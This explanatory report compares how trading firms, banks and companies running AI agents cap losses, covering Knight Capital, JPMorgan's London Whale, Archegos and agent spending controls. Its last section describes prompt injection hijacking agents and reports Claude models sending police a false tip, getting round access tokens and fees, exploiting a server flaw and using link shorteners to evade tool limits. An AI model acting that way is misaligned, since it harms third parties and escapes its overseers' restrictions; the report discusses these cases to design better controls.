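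The fund can cut a manager's capital before his losses reach a threshold. One Millennium manager started with 2 billion dollars and had 1.5 billion after falling out of favour. Under the reported rule, he should have been able to lose 100 million before any cut, but eFinancialCareers says Bloomberg's account implies that he had less room. Multi-manager funds also give more capital to managers who do well, but the reported rule sets no profit at which a manager automatically receives more, so increases appear to depend on the fund's judgement.

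Tight loss limits also favour some kinds of trading over others. A manager who bets on interest rates or currencies may need to hold a position for months and take losses along the way. A 5 per cent limit can force that manager out before the bet can pay off, even if the judgement was right.

Loss limits can also deepen a market fall. In August 2024, as traders rushed to unwind bets financed with cheap yen loans, at least six traders at Millennium, Balyasny and BlueCrest had their positions liquidated or their teams shut, according to Bloomberg's *BlueCrest Millennium pods faced quick closure after turmoil* (2024). When several funds hold similar positions, one fund's forced sales push down the price and can take the next fund past its own limit. Hedgeweek's *Multi strats troubled by Trump trade war* reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has warned that rapid selling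 by such funds could amplify market swings and threaten financial stability. Limits that each protect one fund from one manager can together turn separate positions into connected exposures, which can all go wrong at once because they share a cause.

### Blocking an order before it reaches the market

Pre-trade controls check each order before it is sent and refuse any that break a rule, whereas a loss limit acts after the firm has lost money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made these controls compulsory in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges. The rule covers both their own trades and their customers'.

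The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a firm's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that look like duplicates and orders with an abnormal price or size, whether they come singly or in a burst. The controls must also block any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset total. These limits on single orders, bursts and totals correspond to the retailer's ceiling on each refund, its limit on the rate of refunds and its total budget. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

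Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had a limit that wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. On 1 August 2012, it began using new code in the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and it hadn't retested the function afterward.

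A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

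Knight's unwanted trades went into an account with a position limit of $2 million, but no software stopped orders when the account exceeded it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held trades from several sources.

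Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about 2.5 million dollars a second that morning. At that pace, an automatic block at 2 million dollars would have stopped the orders in under a second. If the blocked position had lost the same share of its value as the full one, about 7 per cent, the loss would have been roughly 140,000 dollars.

A block has to count the firm's outstanding orders as well as its positions. Knight's position limits for its trading groups left these orders out. A trader with no shares and ten unfilled $1 million buy orders has a position of zero, but could own $10 million of shares a moment later.

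Knight's staff had several chances to stop the fault. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff didn't act on them. Once trading began, technicians tried to fix the software while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too. Knight had given them no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

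Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had one for certain strategies. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk mistakenly used test data and lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. In its compliance review, it listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but likewise didn't consider what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the SEC's (2013) first enforcement action under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

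### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's trading losses in 2012 happened more slowly, and the bank's managers received many warnings. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) describes the losses. The title refers to a London trader whom others in the market called the London Whale because his positions were so large.

The trades belonged to the bank's chief investment office, which invested deposits the bank hadn't lent out. The office held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will fail to pay their debts. In the first three months of 2012, the net amount of debt these contracts covered rose from $51 billion to $157 billion.

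One of the office's limits capped its value at risk at $95 million. Value at risk is an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only on its worst few days. In January 2012 the office exceeded the $95 million limit and pushed the whole bank over its separate limit of $125 million. Senior executives, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the office adopted a new model, which cut its estimated value at risk by about half. This ended the breach without any reduction in the positions, and the traders kept adding to them.

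An analyst in the chief investment office had developed the new model. In May, the bank found errors in how the office had implemented it and went back to the old one. A better model can correctly produce a lower estimate, but the bank should then have checked whether the limit still allowed the same amount of risk. If the new model gave half the old figure for the same positions, an equivalent limit would have been about $47.5 million rather than $95 million.

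The office had other limits, and between January and April it breached its limits and advisory thresholds more than 330 times. Senate investigators found that managers largely ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. In February, a separate risk measure indicated that the portfolio could lose 6.3 billion dollars in a very bad year, and a senior risk officer in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The portfolio eventually lost at least 6.2 billion. The two figures are this close partly by luck, but the estimate was a good reason to examine the positions.

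The traders also influenced their own reported losses. They had usually valued their contracts near the middle of the range of market prices, but in early 2012 they began choosing more favourable values within it. The bank later reduced its reported first-quarter income by 660 million dollars. A loss limit based on the traders' valuations would have taken effect too late.

### What makes a limit bind

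The limits at Millennium, Knight and JPMorgan differed less in their size than in what happened when someone reached them:

| Limit | Who or what could loosen it | What happened at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Millennium's reported 5 per cent loss limit | The fund's management | The manager loses half their capital |
| Knight's 2-million-dollar position limit | Nobody needed to, because it blocked nothing | The software kept sending orders |
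| JPMorgan's value-at-risk limits | Senior executives, or a change of model | The bank raised one limit and changed the measurement |

A limit is more likely to bind if the person who sets it doesn't profit from the trades. A trader with a losing position usually has an argument for keeping it, and may sincerely believe the price is about to recover. Someone whose bonus depends on the same position will find that argument easier to accept. Seniority alone isn't enough, since JPMorgan's chief executive approved its limit increase.

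Traders shouldn't control the inputs to their own limits either. A trader who can't raise the limits may still be able to get around a loss limit by reporting a smaller loss, or a risk limit by getting a more lenient model. A firm can guard against this by having a separate team value the positions. When it changes a model, it can run the old and new models together for a few months and reset the limit to allow the same positions as before.

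It also matters whether trading stops or continues by default. At Knight, trading continued until someone worked out what was wrong and decided to stop it. At JPMorgan, traders could keep adding to the portfolio while managers debated whether the limits were sensible. If the software refuses further orders at the limit, traders can't add to the position while managers deliberate, and whoever wants to continue has to explain why. They may well be right, in which case the firm can approve a temporary increase, after which the old limit returns unless someone approves another.

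An automatic stop can do harm if it blocks every order. A firm in Knight's position, with billions of dollars in unwanted positions, needs to sell shares it bought and buy back shares it sold short. Its software should therefore refuse orders that increase its exposure but accept those that reduce it. People still have to decide how fast to trade, since selling everything at once can push the price down and increase the loss.

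## How do banks set and raise credit limits?

Before a bank lends, it has to decide how much it is willing to lose. Unlike a trading firm, which can sell a position it no longer wants, a bank usually can't demand a loan back early just because it has changed its mind about the borrower.

### Expected loss

Banks estimate the average loss on a loan by multiplying three numbers:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount exposed

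Suppose a bank lends a shopkeeper 10,000 dollars for a year. It thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that she will default, or fail to repay. If she defaults, it expects to lose 60 per cent of the money and recover the rest by selling her stock. The expected loss is 2% × 60% × 10,000 = 120 dollars, which the bank can cover by charging about 1.2 percentage points more interest.

A loan of 10 million dollars on the same terms has an expected loss of 120,000 dollars, the same as 1,000 loans of 10,000 dollars combined, but the risks are very different. If the bank lends to 1,000 shopkeepers who default independently of one another, about 20 will default in a typical year, and almost never as many as 50. The single large loan has a 98 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 2 per cent chance of losing 6 million dollars. A bank with only 5 million dollars of its own money would fail if that loan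 defaulted, even if it had charged enough interest to cover the expected loss.

A bank's estimate of the probability that a borrower will default may be wrong. A cap on lending to each borrower limits the bank's loss if it has misjudged that borrower, but not if it has misjudged a whole group of borrowers, such as shopkeepers.

### The Basel limit

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees international standards on how much capital banks need for the risks they take. Its minimum capital requirements assume that a bank has spread its lending over infinitely many tiny loans. Real banks' lending is more concentrated, so the committee's *Large exposures* standard also limits a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25 per cent of its Tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs losses while the bank stays in business. The limit is 15 per cent when one of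 the world's most systemically important banks is exposed to another. Exposures to governments are exempt.

A bank with 1 billion dollars of Tier 1 capital can therefore risk at most 250 million on one borrower. If it lost all of that, it would still have three quarters of its core capital. The cap is meant to keep the bank from failing, so a bank that also wants to avoid large losses it could survive has to set lower limits of its own.

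Banks must treat borrowers who would probably fail together as one. Suppose the same bank lends 150 million dollars to a carmaker and 150 million to a firm that sells most of its parts to that carmaker. Each loan is below the limit, but if the parts firm couldn't easily find another buyer, the bank has a single exposure of 300 million, which breaks the rule. The bank must also combine two borrowers if one controls the other, and it must assume control when one owns more than half of the other's voting rights. Two borrowers may also be connected if one has guaranteed a large amount of the other's debt, or if both expect to repay from the same source of income. The same reasoning could apply to several copies of one AI model.

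Banks can't investigate every possible link, so the standard requires them to look for economic dependence only when their exposure to a borrower exceeds 5 per cent of Tier 1 capital. A bank may treat two closely related borrowers separately if it can show its supervisor that one could survive the other's failure by finding new customers or funding in time.

A guarantee can shift a bank's exposure from the borrower to the guarantor. When an insurer guarantees 50 million dollars of the carmaker's loan, the bank must add an exposure to the insurer if it subtracts that amount from its exposure to the carmaker.

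### What happens when a credit card limit is higher

Banks usually rely on statistical scores to set limits for consumers. The most common in the United States is the FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850 and reflects a person's payment history, use of existing credit, length of credit history and new accounts. Some banks divide customers into bands by score and give each band a different limit. In one group of cards, the average limit was about $2,900 for customers with a score of 714 and about $5,600 for those with 715.

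*Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions to Consumers Who Want to Borrow?* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2018) used such jumps to measure the effects of a higher limit. People just above and just below a cutoff are nearly identical, so any sudden difference in their later behaviour is probably due to the limit. The data covered 8.5 million cards issued by the eight largest US banks between 2008 and 2013 and contained 743 cutoffs, at which the limit rose by an average of $1,472.

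| | Score up to 660 | 661–700 | 701–740 | Above 740 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average starting limit (dollars) | 2,561 | 4,324 | 4,830 | 6,941 |
| Extra debt on the card after a year, per extra dollar of limit (cents) | 58 | 47 | 43 | 23 |
| Change in the chance of falling 90 days behind within four years, per extra 1,000 dollars of limit (percentage points) | +1.16 | +0.80 | +0.74 | −0.17 |
| Extra debt written off over four years, per extra dollar of limit (cents) | 21.6 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 3.7 |
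| Extra profit over four years, per extra dollar of limit (cents) | 0.2 | −3.3 | −2.9 | −0.4 |
| Average total profit per card over four years (dollars) | 365 | 126 | 55 | 75 |

Given higher limits, the highest-scoring customers mostly moved debt from other cards, and their total card debt didn't rise measurably. The lowest-scoring customers borrowed more overall and were more likely to fall behind on payments. A higher limit can therefore make default more likely, so doubling a limit can more than double the bank's expected loss.

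Customers who default also seem to use more of their extra credit than others do. With 1,000 dollars of extra credit, about 15.7 per cent of the lowest-scoring group fell at least 90 days behind within four years. If those customers had borrowed the average 58 cents of each extra dollar, the bank would have written off about 9 cents, but write-offs rose by 21.6 cents per extra dollar. The additional defaulters' existing debts explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. A bank assessing its exposure on a card should therefore look at the limit, even if the customer currently owes little.

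The lowest-scoring group was the most profitable on average, but raising its limits would have earned the banks almost nothing. Banks collect fees and interest on the credit these customers already have, while extending more credit brings in less additional revenue and leads to more defaults. Each additional 1,000 dollars of limit would reduce the profit on the next dollar of limit by an estimated 6.8 cents in this group and 0.4 cents in the highest-scoring one. These estimates assume that profit on the next dollar falls in a straight line as limits rise, but the ranking of the groups doesn't depend on that assumption.

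Card issuers adjust credit limits much more than interest rates. Between 2000 and 2015, the gap between the highest and lowest average credit limit was 86 per cent of the limit in 2000, compared with 15 per cent for interest rates. Economists have proposed adverse selection as one explanation, since a lower rate may mainly attract customers who are more likely to default.

### Starting small and raising the limit

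A lender can also start with a small credit line and increase it as the customer repays. It might give a new customer a limit of 500 dollars, then raise it to 1,000 after six months of on-time payments and to 2,000 after another year. If the customer defaults early, the lender loses little. The chance of a higher limit gives the customer a reason to keep paying.

Agarwal and colleagues studied higher starting limits rather than increases that customers had earned by repaying. Customers with a year of good payments may use extra credit more carefully than new customers do. The study also found that when banks gave nearly indistinguishable customers different starting limits, 85 to 93 percent of the difference remained three years after the cards were issued. Any increases the banks gave in the meantime did little to close the gap.

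Repaying a small debt is limited evidence that a borrower can repay a large one. A customer with 150 dollars to spare each month can pay off a 100-dollar bill every month, and her record will look the same as that of someone ten times richer. But if she fully used a 10,000-dollar line at 20 per cent a year, the interest would be about 167 dollars a month, which is more than she can spare, so she could never pay it off.

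A larger debt can also make someone less willing to repay. Bankruptcy brings legal fees and lost access to credit, and if these are roughly the same whatever a person owes, it becomes more attractive as the debt grows. Some borrowers may build a good record so they can default on a large sum later. And if a customer made a year of payments while she had a job, the bank still knows little about whether she would repay without one.

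The lender also may not know how much the customer can borrow elsewhere. The customers near the cutoffs had an average of 11 credit cards with combined limits of $33,533. US lenders can see much of this in credit bureau records, but a customer can run up debt on the other cards after the lender has checked.

A bank can get better evidence about larger limits by giving them to a randomly chosen group of customers and comparing that group's defaults with those of other customers. Card issuers run such trials. The extra defaults cost the bank money, so it makes sense to keep the group small.

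### Limits on trading counterparties

With an ordinary loan, the bank knows how much it has lent. With a trading counterparty, the debt changes whenever market prices move.

Suppose a fund wants to profit from a rise in 25,000 dollars' worth of shares without buying them. It can sign a swap with a bank. The bank pays the fund for any rise in the price, and the fund pays the bank for any fall. The fund also pays interest. The bank buys the shares, so its gains and losses on them cancel out those on the swap. The bank is at risk only if the fund stops paying after the shares have fallen.

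The bank's current exposure is what the fund owes it now. If the shares fall to 20,000 dollars, the fund owes 5,000. It normally has to pay this at once as variation margin, which is collateral that covers price changes so far. The bank also takes initial margin at the start, to cover further losses between the fund's last payment and the sale of the shares by the bank. If the initial margin is 5,000 dollars and the shares lose 7,000 in that time, the bank loses 2,000.

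Potential future exposure is a high-percentile estimate of what the counterparty could owe later. The bank simulates thousands of possible price movements, calculates its loss in each after subtracting margin, and takes, say, the 95th percentile. Suppose a fund holds a $100 million position, and in 5 per cent of simulations the shares lose more than $12 million before the bank can sell them. Potential future exposure is then $4.5 million if the fund has posted $7.5 million of initial margin, and zero if it has posted $20 million.

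Even when this figure is zero, the bank would lose 20 million dollars if the shares fell by 40 per cent before it could sell them. The Basel Committee's *Guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024) therefore also call for stress tests, in which the bank calculates its loss in a specified disaster, however unlikely. They also recommend simple totals that need no model, such as the gross value of a client's positions. A bank should set limits on several of these measures because each has its own weaknesses.

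One of those weaknesses is that a client's debt may grow for the same reason the client becomes unable to pay. Banks call this wrong-way risk. A fund that has borrowed heavily to bet on five stocks will owe its bank the most on the day those stocks collapse, when it has the least money. Multiplying an average probability of default by an average exposure then understates the expected loss.

Initial margin can also shrink relative to the position. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) gives the example of a 25,000-dollar position with 5,000 of initial margin, or 20 per cent. If the shares rise to 30,000 dollars, the bank pays the client the 5,000 gain. Under static margin, the client's deposit stays at 5,000, which is now 16.7 per cent of the position. Under dynamic margin, the bank recalculates the deposit and keeps another 1,000 dollars to maintain the 20 per cent.

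### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos was a family office, a private firm that invested the wealth of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang. It bet on a few companies' shares, mostly through swaps with several banks. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated its collapse for Credit Suisse's board.

Until 2019, Archegos gave Credit Suisse initial margin averaging 20 per cent on its swaps. That year it asked for better terms, saying that another bank required less margin, and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5 per cent. The decision had some basis at the time. The swaps were mostly bets on falling prices, which partly offset the shares Archegos held in another account at the bank. Its total margin was also almost three times the loss Credit Suisse expected in a severe crash.

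Archegos then changed its bets. By September 2020 it had 9.5 billion dollars of positions at the bank, more than three quarters of them bets on rising prices, and its margin on swaps averaged 5.9 per cent. Credit Suisse's contract allowed it to demand more initial margin at three days' notice, but it left the old terms in place. Its own measures showed the problem:

| Date | Measure | Limit (million dollars) | Exposure (million dollars) |
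|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | 20 | More than 200 |
| 22 July 2020 | Loss in a severe crash | 250 | 828 |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | 20 | Almost 530 |
| 1 September 2020 | Loss in a bad week | 250 | Almost 500 |

The last row uses a milder scenario because the business side, which earned money from Archegos, had persuaded the risk department to adopt it. Archegos exceeded the limit even under this scenario. As at JPMorgan, managers had changed the measurement while the positions stayed large. Early in 2021, the risk department lowered Archegos's credit rating. The bank's guidance allowed a client with the new rating a potential exposure limit of only 10 million dollars, but the department raised Archegos's limit to 50 million and doubled its scenario limit to 500 million.

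Staff had paid little attention to the potential exposure figures because they distrusted a new method of calculating them. The method may well have been faulty, but the bank eventually lost about ten times the August figure, partly because Archegos's positions at the bank more than doubled in the meantime.

At a committee meeting in September 2020, the head of the business's own risk unit noted that Archegos had never missed a margin call, even in that year's turbulent markets. This was evidence that Archegos could pay what banks had asked of it so far, but much weaker evidence about the larger and more concentrated portfolio that followed. For much of that autumn, Archegos didn't have to pay Credit Suisse anything because the shares in its portfolio were rising. The bank had to pay Archegos almost $1.13 billion between October and December.

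In February 2021, Archegos agreed to provide $500 million of additional initial margin, mostly by converting money it already had at Credit Suisse. The bank's engineers calculated that dynamic margin, under the rules already in force for Archegos's other account, would require another $3 billion. The head of the risk unit, who had previously handled Archegos as a salesman, asked for less strict rules, and his team proposed terms that would require about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the proposal. On 8 March, the committee decided to ask for $250 million if the talks made no progress. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank instead paid Archegos $2.4 billion of excess variation margin at its request.

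The following week, several of Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply. Other banks had demanded margin too, and by 25 March, when Credit Suisse asked for more than 2.8 billion dollars, Archegos had run out of cash. It told its banks that it had 120 billion dollars in positions but only 9 to 10 billion of its own money. In February, a Credit Suisse analyst had worried that Archegos held the same shares elsewhere and that margin calls by other banks could force it to sell, but Credit Suisse never found out how large those positions were. It declared Archegos in default on 26 March and lost about 5.5 billion dollars. The additional 3 billion of margin, if Archegos had paid it, would have covered more than half of that loss.

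The Basel Committee wrote its 2024 guidelines partly in response to the Archegos losses. It recommends that people outside the business units set the limits and approve exceptions. A breach caused by rising prices should get the same scrutiny as one caused by new trades. If staff suspect that bad data caused a breach, they should approve a temporary exception of a suitable size while they fix the data. Clients who disclose less should get lower limits or pay more margin. Banks should also test whether their models would have predicted losses like those from Archegos.

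The guidelines also advise against letting competition override these policies. This advice can be hard to follow when the client could move to another bank. When Credit Suisse's risk staff proposed asking Archegos for another 1 billion dollars of initial margin, the business side objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". If Archegos had moved all its business, Credit Suisse would have lost the fees but avoided the 5.5-billion-dollar loss.

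## What caps do deployed AI agents run under?

Companies cap what their AI agents spend in much the same ways that banks and trading firms cap people. The companies also have to limit actions that spend no money, such as deleting a file or sending a message, and suitable limits for these are harder to set.

### What each kind of cap limits

Fireblocks, a company that holds and transfers digital currency for businesses, offers controls for AI agents that buy data and other services online. A business gives each agent its own account and can then cap each payment, cap the total per hour or day, list the recipients the agent may pay, and require a person to approve payments above a threshold. The account balance also caps what the agent can spend.

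| Cap | Example | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | 1 dollar a payment | The loss from one mistake | The agent repeats the mistake thousands of times |
| Per unit of time | 200 dollars a day | The speed of the loss | The loss continues every day until someone notices |
| Cumulative | 500 dollars in the account | The total loss before a refill | Automatic refills renew the exposure |
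| By recipient or tool | Twelve approved suppliers | Where the money can go | The agent buys the wrong thing from an approved supplier |
| Approval threshold | A person approves anything above 50 dollars | Large mistakes | The agent makes many purchases of 45 dollars |
| By reversibility | Refundable bookings only | The loss that remains after a correction | Nobody checks before the cancellation deadline |

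Suppose an agent may pay at most 1 dollar at a time for data. At 6 p.m. on Friday, a bug makes it start buying the same 1-dollar page every two seconds, and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday. It loses 113,400 dollars in those 63 hours, although every payment complies with the cap. With an additional cap of 200 dollars per calendar day, it could lose at most 800 dollars over the four days. If the account held 500 dollars and nobody refilled it, the loss would stop at 500 dollars.

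Fireblocks recommends both a daily cap and a small balance, since each limits the loss if someone sets the other wrongly. If the finance team puts 50,000 dollars in the account by mistake, the daily cap limits the weekend's loss to 800 dollars. If the team types 20,000 instead of 200 for the daily cap, the agent can lose only the 500 dollars in the account.

A 200-dollar daily cap that resets at midnight lets an agent spend 200 dollars just before midnight and another 200 just after. Capping spending over any 24-hour period prevents this.

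An approval threshold also needs a limit on the running total. An agent may stay under the threshold without trying to, for instance when a shop lists ten 45-dollar items separately.

A cap based on reversibility protects a company only if someone catches the agent's mistakes while they can still be corrected. If an agent books a $1,000 hotel room with free cancellation until Thursday, the company can get a full refund before the deadline but may get nothing back after it.

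Some companies let agents operate their computer systems, where a mistake could lose data or break a service. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes limits for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs a company's programs across many servers. One sample rule prevents an agent from deleting a program or cutting its running copies to zero. To delete something, the agent must submit the change for a person to review.

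The rule still allows an agent to cut a busy program from 100 copies to 1, which could be almost as bad as deleting it. The company could forbid any single change of more than 20 per cent, but ten 20 per cent cuts in a row would leave about 11 copies. It would need a cumulative limit here too, such as a minimum of 60 copies.

### Why the cap should sit outside the agent

A company can write a cap into the agent's instructions, build it into the agent's program, or have a separate service enforce it. Fireblocks uses a separate service, and the program it supplies for agents that make payments contains no spending cap.

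When the agent asks for a paid service, the seller quotes a price. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign the payment, and Fireblocks checks the amount, the running total and the recipient against the company's rules. If the payment is above the approval threshold, a manager gets a request on their phone. If it breaks a rule, Fireblocks refuses to sign. The seller can't collect the money without a valid signature, and the agent never holds the secret key needed to sign.

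The separation matters most when someone has taken control of the agent. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a support ticket, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. Podala Narasimha recommends designing every limit on the assumption that the attack has succeeded. Training and careful instructions make misbehaviour less likely, but an attacker can look for cases where they fail. Podala Narasimha's paper reports no measurements and argues only from the design, in which the cap doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

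An attacker who controls the agent can still spend up to the cap if any approved recipient will pass the money on. A long list of approved recipients makes this easier. Fireblocks warns that payments on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records digital currency transfers, can't be reversed, so a badly written rule can cause a permanent loss.

Fireblocks' agent can check that the account holds enough money before it pays, but this check doesn't cap the price. If a seller quotes $400 for a page worth 10 cents and the account holds $500, the agent can pay unless a rule forbids it.

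The company also has to decide who can change the rules. Fireblocks advises requiring two people to approve any change, so that no one can quietly raise an agent's limit alone. It also recommends checking the agent's spending against the ledger and the payment service's records rather than relying on its own report. Self-reporting was a problem at JPMorgan, where traders chose the values that determined their reported losses.

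### Alerts and hard limits

A spending alert notifies someone when an agent has spent a certain amount, while a hard limit stops the agent at that amount. Companies can easily confuse the two because both may be called budgets.

AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* describes five stages of cost control for companies that run agents on its cloud service. Companies at the first stage discover overspending from their monthly bills. At the second, they have basic alerts and account-wide budgets, but only the most expensive agents have limits of their own. At the third, software enforces limits per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, and cuts agents off.

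Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop that costs $40 an hour in model fees, and its spending reaches $100 at 2:30 a.m. A hard limit of $100 would stop it then. If the company relies on an alert that someone reads at 9 a.m., the agent will have spent $360. If the company finds out from billing data two days after spending reached $100, the total will be $2,020. AWS therefore recommends detecting such loops within minutes by monitoring the agent's own activity, such as how often it calls its tools.

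An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and at Knight Capital nobody acted on 97 emails. AWS suggests alerts when an agent's activity is two or three standard deviations from normal. If daily costs followed a normal distribution, a healthy agent's costs would be more than two deviations above normal on about 2.3 per cent of days. A company with 100 agents would get about two false alarms a day, and staff might soon stop reading them. A three-deviation threshold would reduce that to about one a week but miss more real problems.

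In AWS's most advanced stage, alert thresholds update automatically from recent activity. This reduces false alarms as a business grows, but it could hide a gradual problem. If an agent's costs rise by 2 per cent a day, they double in five weeks and the threshold rises with them, whereas a fixed cap would eventually stop the agent.

Hard limits can also cause harm by stopping an agent partway through a task. An agent that cancels one hotel and reaches its limit before booking another leaves the traveller with no room. AWS recommends slowing an agent down as it approaches its limit, so that it can still finish some work. If the looping agent had slowed to a tenth of its speed after spending $100, it would have spent only $126 by nine o'clock. But a slowed agent can still spend any amount if nobody intervenes, so the company also needs a limit at which the agent stops completely.

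### How agents pay for purchases

Shopping agents spend their users' money, and companies disagree about how much authority to give them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026. Its agents can pay merchants, but the user must approve every purchase (Wagman 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*). Wagman, who founded Integria AI, expects this safeguard to disappear because an agent that needs approval each time is only a faster checkout button. Approval is inconvenient, but it gives the user a chance to spot a wrong date or size before paying.

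Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced Agent Profiles on 21 October. Customers can either approve every purchase or let an agent buy on its own up to a spending limit, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Rijo's *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (2026) gives limits of 50 and 100 dollars as examples and notes that agents never see the customer's card number. Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026) reported that the profiles, planned for November, also let customers track an agent's orders and withdraw its access. A monthly spending limit protects the customer much better than a per-order limit.

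Walmart's profiles also keep an agent's orders separate from the customer's own. If an agent logs in with the customer's password, a retailer can't apply a special limit to it, because the retailer can't tell its orders from the customer's.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab permit outside agents read-only access but block them from moving money. Schwab says it blocks between 10 and 99 unauthorised login attempts by agents each week, a figure that can't include agents it mistakes for customers. Amazon also blocks outside shopping agents, according to The Straits Times.

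A bank could issue a card just for the agent, as a middle option between blocking it completely and giving it access to the customer's main card. FIS, which processes payments for banks, called in October 2026 for virtual cards with a preset spending limit, a list of permitted merchants and an automatic expiry date. For example, a traveller might give an agent a card that can spend up to 600 dollars at one airline until Friday. A thief who stole the number couldn't use it at an electronics shop, and the agent couldn't use it next month for a purchase the traveller had forgotten authorising.

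### What a signed payment record proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates signed records, called mandates, of what the user asked for and approved. The digital signature lets a shop or payment company check who issued a mandate and whether anyone has altered it. In a dispute, mandates can show the limits the user approved and what information each party received.

These records don't prove that the agent understood the user. Wagman gives the example of a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised the spending, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. If the mandate had included the travel dates, the airline's software could have rejected the booking. A wish to be near the beach is harder to turn into a rule software can check, and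 a rule can't cover a preference the family never mentioned.

Wagman adds that a signature can't show whether the agent acted in the user's interest or whether a seller had paid to influence it. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, points out that AP2 also doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the records.

Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. A 30-dollar spending cap wouldn't prevent this, because the user authorized the agent to search but not to spend. The shop might accept the order because the user had given the agent general access to the account weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy exists only in the agent company's records.

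Luitel proposes turning each request into rules that other companies can check. For the shirt, the rules would allow 15 minutes of searching and forbid the agent from buying anything or authorizing another agent to buy. The user would approve the rules before the agent started, and the shop would check them at checkout, where it could block a purchase before any money moved. This adds a step to every task, and a user who approves the rules without reading them may miss a mistake in how they translate the request.

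### When the harm involves no spending

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases where its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways the company didn't intend. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

In one case, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved killing and used its form to tell the police that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby,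 although the page contained no description of the killer.

The Philadelphia police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

The model made no purchase, so even a spending cap of zero would have made no difference. The delay also shows why harm that involves no spending can be hard to control. Someone checking the accounts will usually notice a missing 500 dollars, but a false message to a stranger may not appear in any record the company routinely checks. An agent that sent ten such messages a day would have sent 720 by the time Anthropic found the first.

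In other cases, Claude worked around a restriction to get data that a site provided only to paying users or users with an access token. A company that looked only at its agent's spending could wrongly conclude that the agent was being economical.

Limits on permissions would have addressed these problems more directly, though each would also have prevented some useful work:

| What Claude did | Possible permission limit | What the limit might miss | What the company would give up |
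|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | No form submissions without approval | A form the reviewer approves by mistake | Quick bookings, applications and some searches |
| Exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server | Access only to approved sites or private copies of sites | A flaw in an approved site | Work on sites nobody listed in advance |
| Worked around a token or fee to reach data | Access only to data sources the company may use | Restricted data within an approved source | Useful sources the agent finds along the way |
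| Used link shorteners to get around limits in its web-reading tool | Checks on the final address as well as the short link | Limits that don't concern the address | Very little |

Reviewing every form before it is sent can take a long time. If an agent tries to submit a form on 3,000 of the 10,000 pages in a test, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each would need 25 hours. The company could instead intercept and record the forms without sending them. It would still learn that the agent would have sent a false tip, but it couldn't test tasks that continue after the form, such as choosing a seat once a booking site has accepted the passenger's name.

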